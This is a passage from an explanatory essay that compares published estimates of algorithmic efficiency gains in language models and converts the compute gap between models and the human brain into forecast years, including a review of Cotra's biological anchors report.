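Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep prices near cost. They kept only models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 4.6x a year. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, and dividing out that effect left a decline of 3.2x a year (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x). On competition-style mathematics problems, the adjusted figure was 3.3x (interval 1.4x to 7.9x).

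The result depends on keeping only the best-value models. When all the open-weight models are included, the adjusted factor for GPQA Diamond drops to 0.85x, which would mean a given score became slightly more expensive, though the interval includes modest progress. The paper suggests that developers often had goals other than scoring well cheaply on these tests. The rate also varies with performance. Across open and closed models, before adjusting for hardware, the price fell 31x a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7x in the lowest.

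Although a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, the cost of running the best available model on the study's three tests rose by 3x to 18x a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer.

The compute ratios between machines and people compare training a model with a person's lifetime of learning, so a rate of 3x a year for running costs doesn't measure how fast those ratios are shrinking, even though it happens to be close to the 2024 estimate for training.

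### Newer estimates and informed guesses

In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at "maybe ~4x/year". Byrnes quotes this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) alongside the 2024 estimate for training and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for running costs, and notes that the three halving times are close, at 6, 8 and 7½ months respectively. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures for training and running costs measure different things and Amodei's is a guess. His guess is an informed one, though, since Anthropic has data on training that outsiders don't.

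Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter, is higher, at 10x a year with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It covers all training compute, including post-training. One of his examples suggests a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, the set of exam-like questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Ho derives the lower rate from this comparison and the scores of other GPT models.

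The most recent estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower again, at 2.5x per year with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 7.5x. The paper combines four earlier figures and works with the natural logarithm of each annual factor, so a factor of e (about 2.7) counts as 1.

| Earlier estimate | Logarithm of annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs on GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 1/2 |
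| Pretraining of language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, which is a gain of 2.5x a year (e^0.92). Running costs get half the weight because Tadepalli wants to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. The average also includes three training estimates, mainly because the price data cover few models and a short period. The last row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that most of the measured gains grow with the scale of training. Dropping that row and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the average to 1.06, or 2.9x a year.

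The pooled figure therefore isn't a clean measure of training efficiency, but it suggests how much uncertainty remains even with the newer data. Tadepalli finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude and calls for better measurement of efficiency in frontier models.

### The annual factors side by side

The table gives all the rates as annual factors. The estimates for training frontier language models, 2.7x and 6x, are the closest match to the compute ratios between machines and people. Each estimate's interval includes the other estimate.

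| Estimate | Quantity | Period | Annual factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7x | none; 1.6x with a shorter AlexNet run |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | training compute for a given ImageNet score | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%); 1.5x–64x with updated data |
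| Ho and colleagues | training compute for a given capability score, frontier models | models up to 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x (95%, across three model families) |
| MIRI | training compute to catch up with an existing model | 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (80%), around an overall guess of 20x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a model at a given GPQA Diamond score, adjusted for hardware | April 2024–November 2025 | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x (90%) |
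| Amodei | algorithmic efficiency, informal guess | 2025 | 4x | none |
| Ho, in the Epoch AI newsletter | all training compute, including post-training, best guess | 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |
| Tadepalli | mixture of running and training efficiency | 2012–2025 | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x (95%) |

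## Turning a ratio into a number of years

An annual factor compounds like interest. If methods become r times as efficient every year, they are r² times as efficient after two years and r^T times as efficient after T years. Machines match the brain once that gain equals the gap, G:

r^T = G

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives T × ln r = ln G, and therefore

T = ln G / ln r

Logarithms to any base give the same answer, because the base cancels out. In base 10, the top of the fraction is the number of orders of magnitude in the gap, and the bottom is the number that researchers gain each year. At 10x a year, Ho's best guess for all training compute, they gain one order of magnitude a year, so a gap of 1,000x closes in three years.

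The table gives the number of years for gaps from 10x to 10,000x. The rates of 3x and 6x are the rounded estimates for training frontier language models, and 60x is MIRI's highest figure for catching up with an existing model. The slowest rate, 1.3x, is roughly what Ajeya Cotra assumed in a 2020 forecast. Some evidence suggests that gains that work at every scale come at that rate or slower.

| Annual factor | 10x gap | 100x gap | 1,000x gap | 10,000x gap |
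|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 26.3 years | 35.1 years |
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The compute gap between a person and Grok 4 is about 500x at Carlsmith's central rate for the brain. At 3x a year, the gap closes in ln(500)/ln(3) = 6.215/1.099, or 5.7 years. As a check, five years of tripling make 243x and six years make 729x. At 6x a year the gap closes in 6.215/1.792, or 3.5 years, and at 1.3x in 6.215/0.262, or 23.7 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would close around the end of 2028 at 6x, in early 2031 at 3x and in 2049 at 1.3x.

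### Which input matters more

If the gap is 10,000x rather than 10x, closing it takes 4 times as many years at any given rate of progress. If the rate is 1.3x a year rather than 6x, closing the same gap takes nearly 7 times as many years. A thousandfold disagreement about the brain therefore changes the number of years less than a disagreement of less than fivefold about the rate.

The gap has this limited effect because only its logarithm counts. Doubling the gap adds ln 2/ln r years, which is about eight months at 3x a year and 2.6 years at 1.3x. Small errors in a slow rate change the answer much more, because the logarithm of the gap is divided by ln r, which approaches zero as r approaches 1. Lowering the rate from 60x to 50x lengthens the wait by only 5%, but lowering it from 1.3x to 1.2x lengthens it by 44%. Whitfill says progress in language models could be as much as nine times slower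 than the 2024 estimate. At that extreme, 3x a year would become about 1.13x, and the 500x gap would take about 51 years to close.

The comparison depends on the ranges used, though. The 2024 estimate has a 95% interval of 1.8x to 6.3x a year, so the 500x gap would take 3.4 to 10.6 years to close. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain puts the gap with Grok 4 anywhere from 5x to 50,000x, which would take 1.5 to 9.8 years to close at 3x a year. With these ranges, uncertainty about how much computation the brain does matters about as much as uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. Combining the favourable ends of both ranges gives less than a year, and combining the unfavourable ends gives 18 years. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6x has an even wider interval, which starts at 1x, where ln r is zero and the gap never closes.

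The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same until the gap has closed. A forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 relaxes this by putting a ceiling on algorithmic progress. If v is the gain that steady growth would have produced by a given year, and l is the most that better algorithms can ever deliver, the model uses a gain of

l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

This is almost the same as v while v is small compared with l, and it levels off at l as v grows. The default ceiling, from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, has a median of about 160,000x over early-2020s methods. A ceiling that high would hardly change the numbers in the table. But if the ceiling were lower than the gap, no amount of time would be enough to close it.

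### Adding the growth in compute

Developers can also buy more compute instead of waiting for more efficient methods. According to Epoch AI's trend data, the training compute of the largest models grows by about 5x a year. It grew slightly more slowly from GPT-4 to Grok 4, by 25x in 28 months, or 4x a year.

Suppose training a model to match some human ability would take 1,000 times the compute of the largest training run so far. If training compute grows 5x a year, it will reach that level in ln 1,000/ln 5, or 4.3 years. If algorithms also improve by 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and gets there in about two and a half years.

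In the first case, the efficiency gap does not change. The developer has built a machine with the ability in question, but the machine needed as many operations as it would have needed 4.3 years earlier. In the second case, the thousandfold increase consists of roughly 60x from more compute and 16x from better algorithms. Only the 16x narrows the gap, because adding compute makes up for inefficiency without reducing it.

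Part of the growth in compute comes from better hardware. The number of operations a dollar buys rises by about 1.3x a year, or 1.4x by the figure Gundlach and colleagues used. At 1.3x, hardware gains alone would take 26 years to cover a shortfall of 1,000x on a fixed budget. For compute to grow by 5x a year, developers also have to increase spending on record-breaking runs by about 3.8x a year (5/1.3). If budgets stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, effective compute would grow by 3.9x a year instead of 15x, and the wait would double from two and a half years to five.

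### How long 5x a year can last

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that training runs of around 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute kept growing at its recent pace of 5x a year from Grok 4's release, it would reach that level in 3.7 years, by the spring of 2029. Growth would have to slow to about 3x a year to reach it at the end of 2030 instead. So on this analysis, the recent pace can continue for a few more years, but not into the 2030s.

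Electric power is likely to run short first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Training a model with more than 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take new power plants, many more chip factories, and connections fast enough for distant data centres to train it together.

Chip sales suggest that supply could become tight even sooner. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by about 2.5x a year, while that used in the largest training runs has been growing by about 5x. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of the world's new chips will double every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% in under seven years, leaving none for experiments or customers.

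Money would set a limit at around the same time. Epoch AI's 2023 model starts from an estimated cost of $61 million for that year's largest run. If the cost grew 3.8x a year, it would reach roughly $760 billion by 2030. The model's 80% interval for the most that anyone would ever spend on a single run is 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. That interval spans a factor of 100, so it does little to narrow down the date, but at that rate the cost would pass the bottom in 2027 and even the top in about 2031.

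Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic than these calculations might suggest. It judges that investment, hardware, energy and data can all continue on trend to 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

It is easy to set such limits too low. Epoch AI once projected that the largest run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used an estimated six times the central figure and more than three times the upper bound. The same projection has growth slowing from about 3.6x a year in the late 2020s to 2.4x in the 2030s and 1.9x in the 2040s.

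The conversion can easily include such a slowdown by calculating each period separately. If the shortfall is 10,000x, counted from Grok 4, compute growth at a constant 5x a year would cover it in 5.7 years. If growth drops to 2.4x a year once developers have used up the factor of 400, the remaining 25x takes another 3.7 years, for a total of 7.4 years.

### The gap that widens with spending

The ratio of the compute used in the largest training run to the compute used in a human lifetime rose from 20 for GPT-4 to 500 for Grok 4 in a little over two years. It rose because xAI had far more chips than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, not because methods got worse. xAI trained a better model with those chips.

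This makes the largest training run a bad measure of efficiency. The next table extends both trends from Grok 4, with training compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year. For simplicity, it treats Grok 4 as equal in ability to a person.

| Years after Grok 4 | Largest run divided by a human lifetime | Compute to match Grok 4 divided by a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
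| 1 | 2,500 | 167 |
| 2 | 12,500 | 56 |
| 3 | 62,500 | 19 |

Recalculating the gap each year from the latest record-breaking model would show it growing 125-fold in three years, even though machines had become 27 times as efficient. Measuring efficiency requires choosing one ability, keeping it fixed from year to year, and comparing the compute that a machine and a person need for it. Only a ratio measured this way shrinks by a factor of r each year, so only such a ratio can be used as G in the formula.

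The 500x for Grok 4 is a doubtful measure of the efficiency gap, because Grok 4 and a person don't perform equally. Suppose the methods of 2025 would have needed ten times Grok 4's compute to match a person in every area. The true gap would then be 5,000x, and at 3x a year it would close in 7.8 years instead of 5.7. But the developer would need only ten times as much compute to match a person, and at 15x a year effective compute grows that much in ten months. Machines could therefore match people's performance long before they matched people's efficiency. If Grok 4 already does more than a person, the true gap is smaller than 500x.

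The same problem affects word counts, such as the comparison between V4-Pro and a twelve-year-old.

### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a "transformative model", one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were at work.

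She first estimated how much compute such a model would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody could know this directly, so she used several biological quantities as reference points, which she called anchors. She gave most of the weight to neural networks that run about as fast as the brain. For these, she multiplied the operations needed to process one second of experience by the seconds of experience in each data point and the number of data points. She put the operations per second of experience at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The length of a data point was her biggest source of uncertainty. It may be a second if the model can tell almost at once whether it has done well, as when it predicts the next word, or years if the model has to learn from projects whose results take years to appear.

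The table gives the medians and weights, partly from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural networks about as fast as the brain, three versions | 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP | 65% |
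| Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is closest to the efficiency gap. Its median is 10,000 times the 10^24 FLOP a person's brain performs by age 32 at 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra thought 10^24 FLOP was implausible as a median, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A median that low would also have implied a good chance that a program with AlphaStar's training compute would be transformative, and AlphaStar wasn't.

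Cotra estimated that technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, using comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines and kidneys or solar panels and leaves. David Schneider-Joseph later pointed out, as *Open Thread 422* reports, that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Over 20 years, however, algorithms improve by a factor of 190 even at 1.3x a year, and by more than 3 billion at 3x. Converting the gap into years of progress requires knowing its size in a particular year, which an estimate that stays the same throughout can't provide.

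Cotra then estimated how quickly developers would approach these totals. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, or improve by about 1.3x a year. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy about 1.3x as much each year. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, or grow 1.4x a year, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Together, these trends would increase effective compute by about 2.4x a year. The resulting probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI had a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and gave an 8% chance that it would arrive before 2030.

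Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which implied progress of 1.7x a year. She chose a slower rate because image classification has a clear benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat, whereas nobody could directly measure progress towards a model that didn't exist yet. That model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as language, vision and movement. She wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the forecast.

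In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that the forecast's date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. He mainly blames the rate Cotra assumed for algorithmic progress, since the actual rate turned out to be about 3x a year. He thinks she was close on hardware prices and spending. Nobody has trained a transformative model yet, so he can only compare her forecast with newer ones.

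Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by 3.6x a year, when it actually grew by 10.7x. The 3.6x may be a slip, because he gives the same figure for the actual growth in physical compute alone, and the assumptions that Epoch AI lists come to 2.4x a year after 2025.

At 2.4x a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 25 billion over the 27 years from 2025 to 2052. The next table shows how soon other growth rates would reach the same total. This rough calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and algorithmic progress, and it replaces her whole probability distribution with one date.

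| Rates after 2025 | Algorithms | Physical compute | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 1.3x | 1.9x | 2052 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 1.7x | 1.9x | 2046 |
| Measured rate for language models | 3x | 1.9x | 2039 |
| Cotra's algorithms, faster compute | 1.3x | 3.6x | 2040 |
| Both changed | 3x | 3.6x | 2035 |

Correcting the rate for algorithms brings the date forward by 13 years, which supports Alexander's point that one badly estimated number can spoil a careful forecast. But correcting only the growth in physical compute brings the date forward by almost as much, so the slow rate for algorithms wasn't the only serious error for the years after 2025. Cotra did expect spending to increase rapidly before 2025, which may be why Alexander judges her spending assumptions more kindly.

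Alexander also reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model and got a date of 2030. But Crox also changed the assumed share of AI research that existing systems could already automate. With the new growth rates alone, he got late 2034, close to the rough calculation's 2035.

The choice of anchor would also have mattered if Cotra had used only one. The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, which takes 34 years to cross at 2.4x a year and 13 years at 10.7x. Alexander finds that the choice of anchors made little difference because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out and the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning from tasks that last hours to days, was near the average.

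Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the forecast as overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices as single fixed values. Epoch AI's 2023 model instead draws each rate from a range and repeats the calculation many times. It also estimates the compute requirement differently, by extrapolating a scaling law to the point where experts could hardly tell a model's scientific writing from a scientist's. Its median date for transformative AI is 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084.

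## What the measured rates are made of

The conversion into years assumes that the annual factor r is the speed at which machines get better at learning. The headline rates are only indirect estimates of that speed. They come from comparing finished models, which differ in training text and scale as well as in method, and attributing to algorithms any improvement that extra compute couldn't explain. If much of that improvement has other causes, machines are catching up with the brain more slowly than 3x a year.

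### Testing the discoveries one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and other MIT researchers, some of whom also wrote the study of falling prices, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain of 2012 to 2023 as the combined effect of individual changes. In ablation experiments, they replaced one modern component of a network with its older counterpart, retrained the network, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the way the network represents word order, and the steps that keep its internal numbers in a manageable range.

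Each of these changes saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older type of network, multiply to 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x. The researchers then added other papers' estimates for better tokenizers, better training text and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token. That brought the total to about 76x, which is still 290 times too small.

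Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network, with the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and nearly all current language models use it. The MIT researchers trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is compute. An LSTM therefore needed 7.9 times the compute to match a weak Transformer and 29 times to match a stronger one. A Transformer with the older components put back had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those components make about the same difference at every scale.

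A scale-dependent improvement is one whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. The Transformer is one example. The Chinchilla correction is another, because the older advice on balancing model size and data did little harm in small training runs and more in large ones. The table shows the researchers' results when they extend their curves to the compute of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP.

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Factor |
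|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352x |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x |
| Changes that work equally well at every scale | 2.6x |
| Total | 3,360x |

The total is 2.1x a year over the eleven years. The first two rows make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, and the third row contributes only 1.09x a year.

These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that the researchers trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and that an earlier version of the paper extended the curves to 10^23. That version put the total above 20,000x, partly because it assumed more compute. In a summary, MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the paper, attributed 91% of that total to the two scale-dependent changes. In the current version, making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger gives totals from 485x to about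 36,000x, but the annual factor over eleven years only varies between 1.8x and 2.6x.

Other work supports the main finding. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates from published machine translation results that the first Transformers were 20 to 50 times as efficient as their rivals, somewhat below the MIT estimate of 77x for 2017 compute levels. The share of gains that work at every scale may be even smaller than the table suggests. That share includes 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which this gain also grows with compute, reaching 7x in one and 20x in the other.

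### How one discovery can look like yearly progress

Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in year 0 and discover nothing else. Each year they use four times as much compute as the year before. Because LSTMs scale worse, an LSTM would need six times as much compute each year to keep up.

| Year | Compute of the new Transformer | Compute an LSTM would need to match it | Gain over the LSTM | Compute a Transformer needs to match the year-0 model |
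|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20x | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 120 | 30x | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 720 | 45x | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 4,320 | 68x | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 25,920 | 101x | 1 |

Anyone measuring progress against the LSTM would report a gain of 1.5x a year, although nobody has improved an algorithm since year 0. The last column shows that the compute needed for a fixed ability hasn't changed. The MIT researchers get a similar result from their fitted curves, where a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and by 0% a year compared with ordinary Transformers.

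Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the 2024 estimate of about 3x a year is mostly an effect of this kind. One commenter doubts this because the estimate draws on models of many sizes and dates, so it could in principle separate the effect of size from that of date. In practice, size and date rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, now thinks a few scale-dependent changes probably explain a large share of the measured gains, though he isn't sure the numbers add up.

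This objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence for fast progress. When Ho and colleagues compared later models directly with GPT-2, the compute needed to match it fell 4.1x a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and the Chinchilla correction reduces compute by only about 1.75x at its size, so most of the gain must come from something else, although the comparison includes few models.

The gap between a machine and a person at a fixed ability behaves like the last column of the table. Today's models use the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, so the 500x ratio for Grok 4 already includes both. Training larger models won't reduce that ratio further. Unless researchers find another improvement as big as the Transformer, the relevant r is the rate of the smaller discoveries, which is well below 2.1x a year.

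### Byrnes's five categories

Byrnes sorts the improvements in language models since 2018 into five categories and tries to put a number on each.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | network design, optimizers | probably under 10x since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer context | ways to process long texts with less memory | very important, no figure |
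| Optimizations for particular hardware | faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | perhaps 20x over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | important, no figure |
| Changes that aren't really about efficiency | learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning, images, tools | none |

His figure of 10x for learning algorithms works out to about 30% a year. It combines up to 3x from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5x from five smaller changes that the MIT researchers studied, and 2x from newer techniques they didn't study.

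Hardware optimizations cut costs without reducing the number of operations, so they don't affect a ratio counted in FLOP. Byrnes suspects that they inflate Amodei's guess of 4x a year, which would compound to 16,000x over seven years. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5x gain from better algorithms, but anyone who also counts the growth in its compute would be counting the same improvement twice. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average over seven years. Byrnes accepts that the rate may have risen somewhat, but he doubts that it was much slower in 2020, when more easy improvements were left to find.

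As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so training became roughly 600 times cheaper in seven years. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown. The last column, added here, gives the equivalent annual factors.

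| Source | Factor | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.29x |
| Learning algorithms | 5x | 1.26x |
| Optimizations | 2.5x | 1.14x |
| Better data | 8x | 1.35x |
| Total | 600x | 2.49x |

Only the total and the hardware trend come from data. Byrnes picked the other three factors to show that his account could explain the total, and he says he has never trained a language model. If his breakdown is roughly right, the number of operations fell 40x (5 × 8), or 1.7x a year, and learning algorithms contributed less than half of that on a logarithmic scale.

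Commenters persuaded Byrnes to revise his post, which had first put progress in learning algorithms at 3x to 5x. One listed more than a dozen recent techniques that the MIT researchers hadn't tested, including a new optimizer, Muon, which the commenter credited with about 2x. Gundlach replied that these fell outside the paper's period, which ends in mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate to 10x. The same commenter pointed out that training runs used 30% of their hardware's theoretical speed on a single chip in 2019 and 38% to 55% on large clusters in 2024 and 2025, so the share has less than doubled. Byrnes rewrote his account of optimizations to say that engineers work hard just to keep this share from falling as the number of chips grows.

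Another objection concerns the last of the five categories. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. Byrnes replied that he never meant to play down its importance and had only left it out of the 10x. His 30% a year therefore covers only the initial training on text, and total progress has probably been faster.

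### Better data and distillation

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience in the field that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 although their designs and training methods are nearly identical. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, close to what the benchmarks test. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child prepared for one exam since birth and Llama 2 to a child who grew up in the jungle. The first child does much better on the exam even if both are equally gifted.

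Millidge had no measurements, but he proposed training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, used up to 10^19 FLOP to train models on the combinations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

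Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by 12x, or 1.51x a year. Replacing the recipe cut it by 3.7x, or 1.24x a year. Changing both cut it by about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year, far less than the 44x from multiplying the two separate gains.

These rates may not hold for large models. Patel and Han note that a small model gains a lot from careful filtering because it has little room for useless text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't show. Most of their datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, so filtering can't produce gains indefinitely.

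Distillation is another source of data progress. Byrnes thinks it is the main reason running costs at a given level of performance have fallen about 3x a year. A commenter objected that distillation should give only a one-time improvement when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that a small model learns more from a better teacher, so small models keep improving as long as the largest ones do.

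It is doubtful that better training data brings machines closer to the brain's efficiency. A student with a better textbook learns more in an hour without becoming a better learner. A child learns a language from whatever the adults nearby say. Training a model on material aimed at certain tests shrinks the ratio between machine and human on those tests, but the model may need as much training as before to learn a skill the material doesn't cover.

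People also learn from selected material, though. Teachers and textbook authors spend years choosing what students see, and a fair comparison would give the machine the same help. Some data progress may therefore only correct a disadvantage that models had when they learned from raw web pages. But this argument only covers gains until the machine's material is as good as the student's. Millidge thinks developers have gone much further, paying experts to write out examples of nearly every task. He takes the need for so many examples as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning, so he now expects human-level AI somewhat later than he did before.

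### Whether progress would slow if compute stopped growing

Algorithmic progress could depend on growing compute in two ways. First, scale-dependent methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Forethought illustrates this with figures from the earlier version of the MIT paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of growing compute, doubling about every 7 months (3.3x per year). At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months (1.9x per year). Nearly all of the gain at constant compute comes from the Transformer.

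The other possibility is that researchers need compute to make discoveries, because they have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with an equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant λ says how much additional experiments help, and β says how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows by a factor of g every year, the growth of A soon settles at

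r = g^(λ/β)

Under this equation, if compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, for example 2.2x a year instead of 5x, ln r also halves. The time to close a gap is ln G/ln r, so it doubles. A rate of 3x a year becomes 1.7x, and the 500x gap takes 11.3 years to close instead of 5.7. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year, and r would fall towards 1.

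The result is less severe if progress depends on researchers as well as chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give staff about two-thirds of the weight, set λ/β to 0.95, and use Epoch AI's figure of 1.6x a year for the growth of OpenAI's staff. If compute grows 5x a year, these numbers imply that algorithms improve by 2.2x a year. The rate falls to 1.7x if compute grows 2.2x a year, and to 1.35x if compute doesn't grow at all.

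The evidence for this model is thin. OpenAI's research compute and the length of the tasks its models can complete both grew exponentially from about 2018 to 2025, but many other things grew over the same years, including the number of researchers. Larger models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families also complete longer tasks in the way the theory predicts, but this doesn't test whether experiments drive discoveries.

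Some evidence also suggests that progress can continue without much more compute. Sanderson and colleagues found that combining improvements that help at every scale made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient. Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities improved over the preceding year although training compute grew little, and he attributes the improvement to better data. Forethought adds that slow past progress at constant compute wouldn't prove much about the future, since today's much larger computers may allow discoveries that nobody could have made at 10^18 FLOP.

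### Choosing a value for r

The next table applies the rates to the 500x compute gap between Grok 4 and a person.

| What r includes | Annual factor | Years to close a 500x gap |
|---|---|---|
| All gains in the 2024 estimate for language models | 3x | 5.7 |
| Gains over the LSTM, MIT paper | 2.1x | 8.4 |
| Training recipes and public datasets, Patel and Han | 1.57x | 13.8 |
| Learning algorithms since 2018, Byrnes | 1.3x | 23.7 |
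| Training recipes alone, Patel and Han | 1.24x | 28.9 |
| Changes that work equally well at every scale, MIT paper | 1.09x | about 70 |

The rates of 1.2x to 1.3x are best for estimating when machines will learn as efficiently as people, because they leave out both better training material and the growing advantage of old discoveries. Someone who thinks the machine should get material as good as a student's could use a rate of up to about 1.6x.

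All the rates below 3x in the table leave out reinforcement learning, which has brought much of the recent progress. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as about 10x more training compute would have achieved, though they used more computation for each answer. Multiplying this by Byrnes's 10x would give 100x since 2018, or about 1.8x a year. At that rate, the 500x gap would take about 11 years to close.

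## Whether data efficiency improves at the same pace

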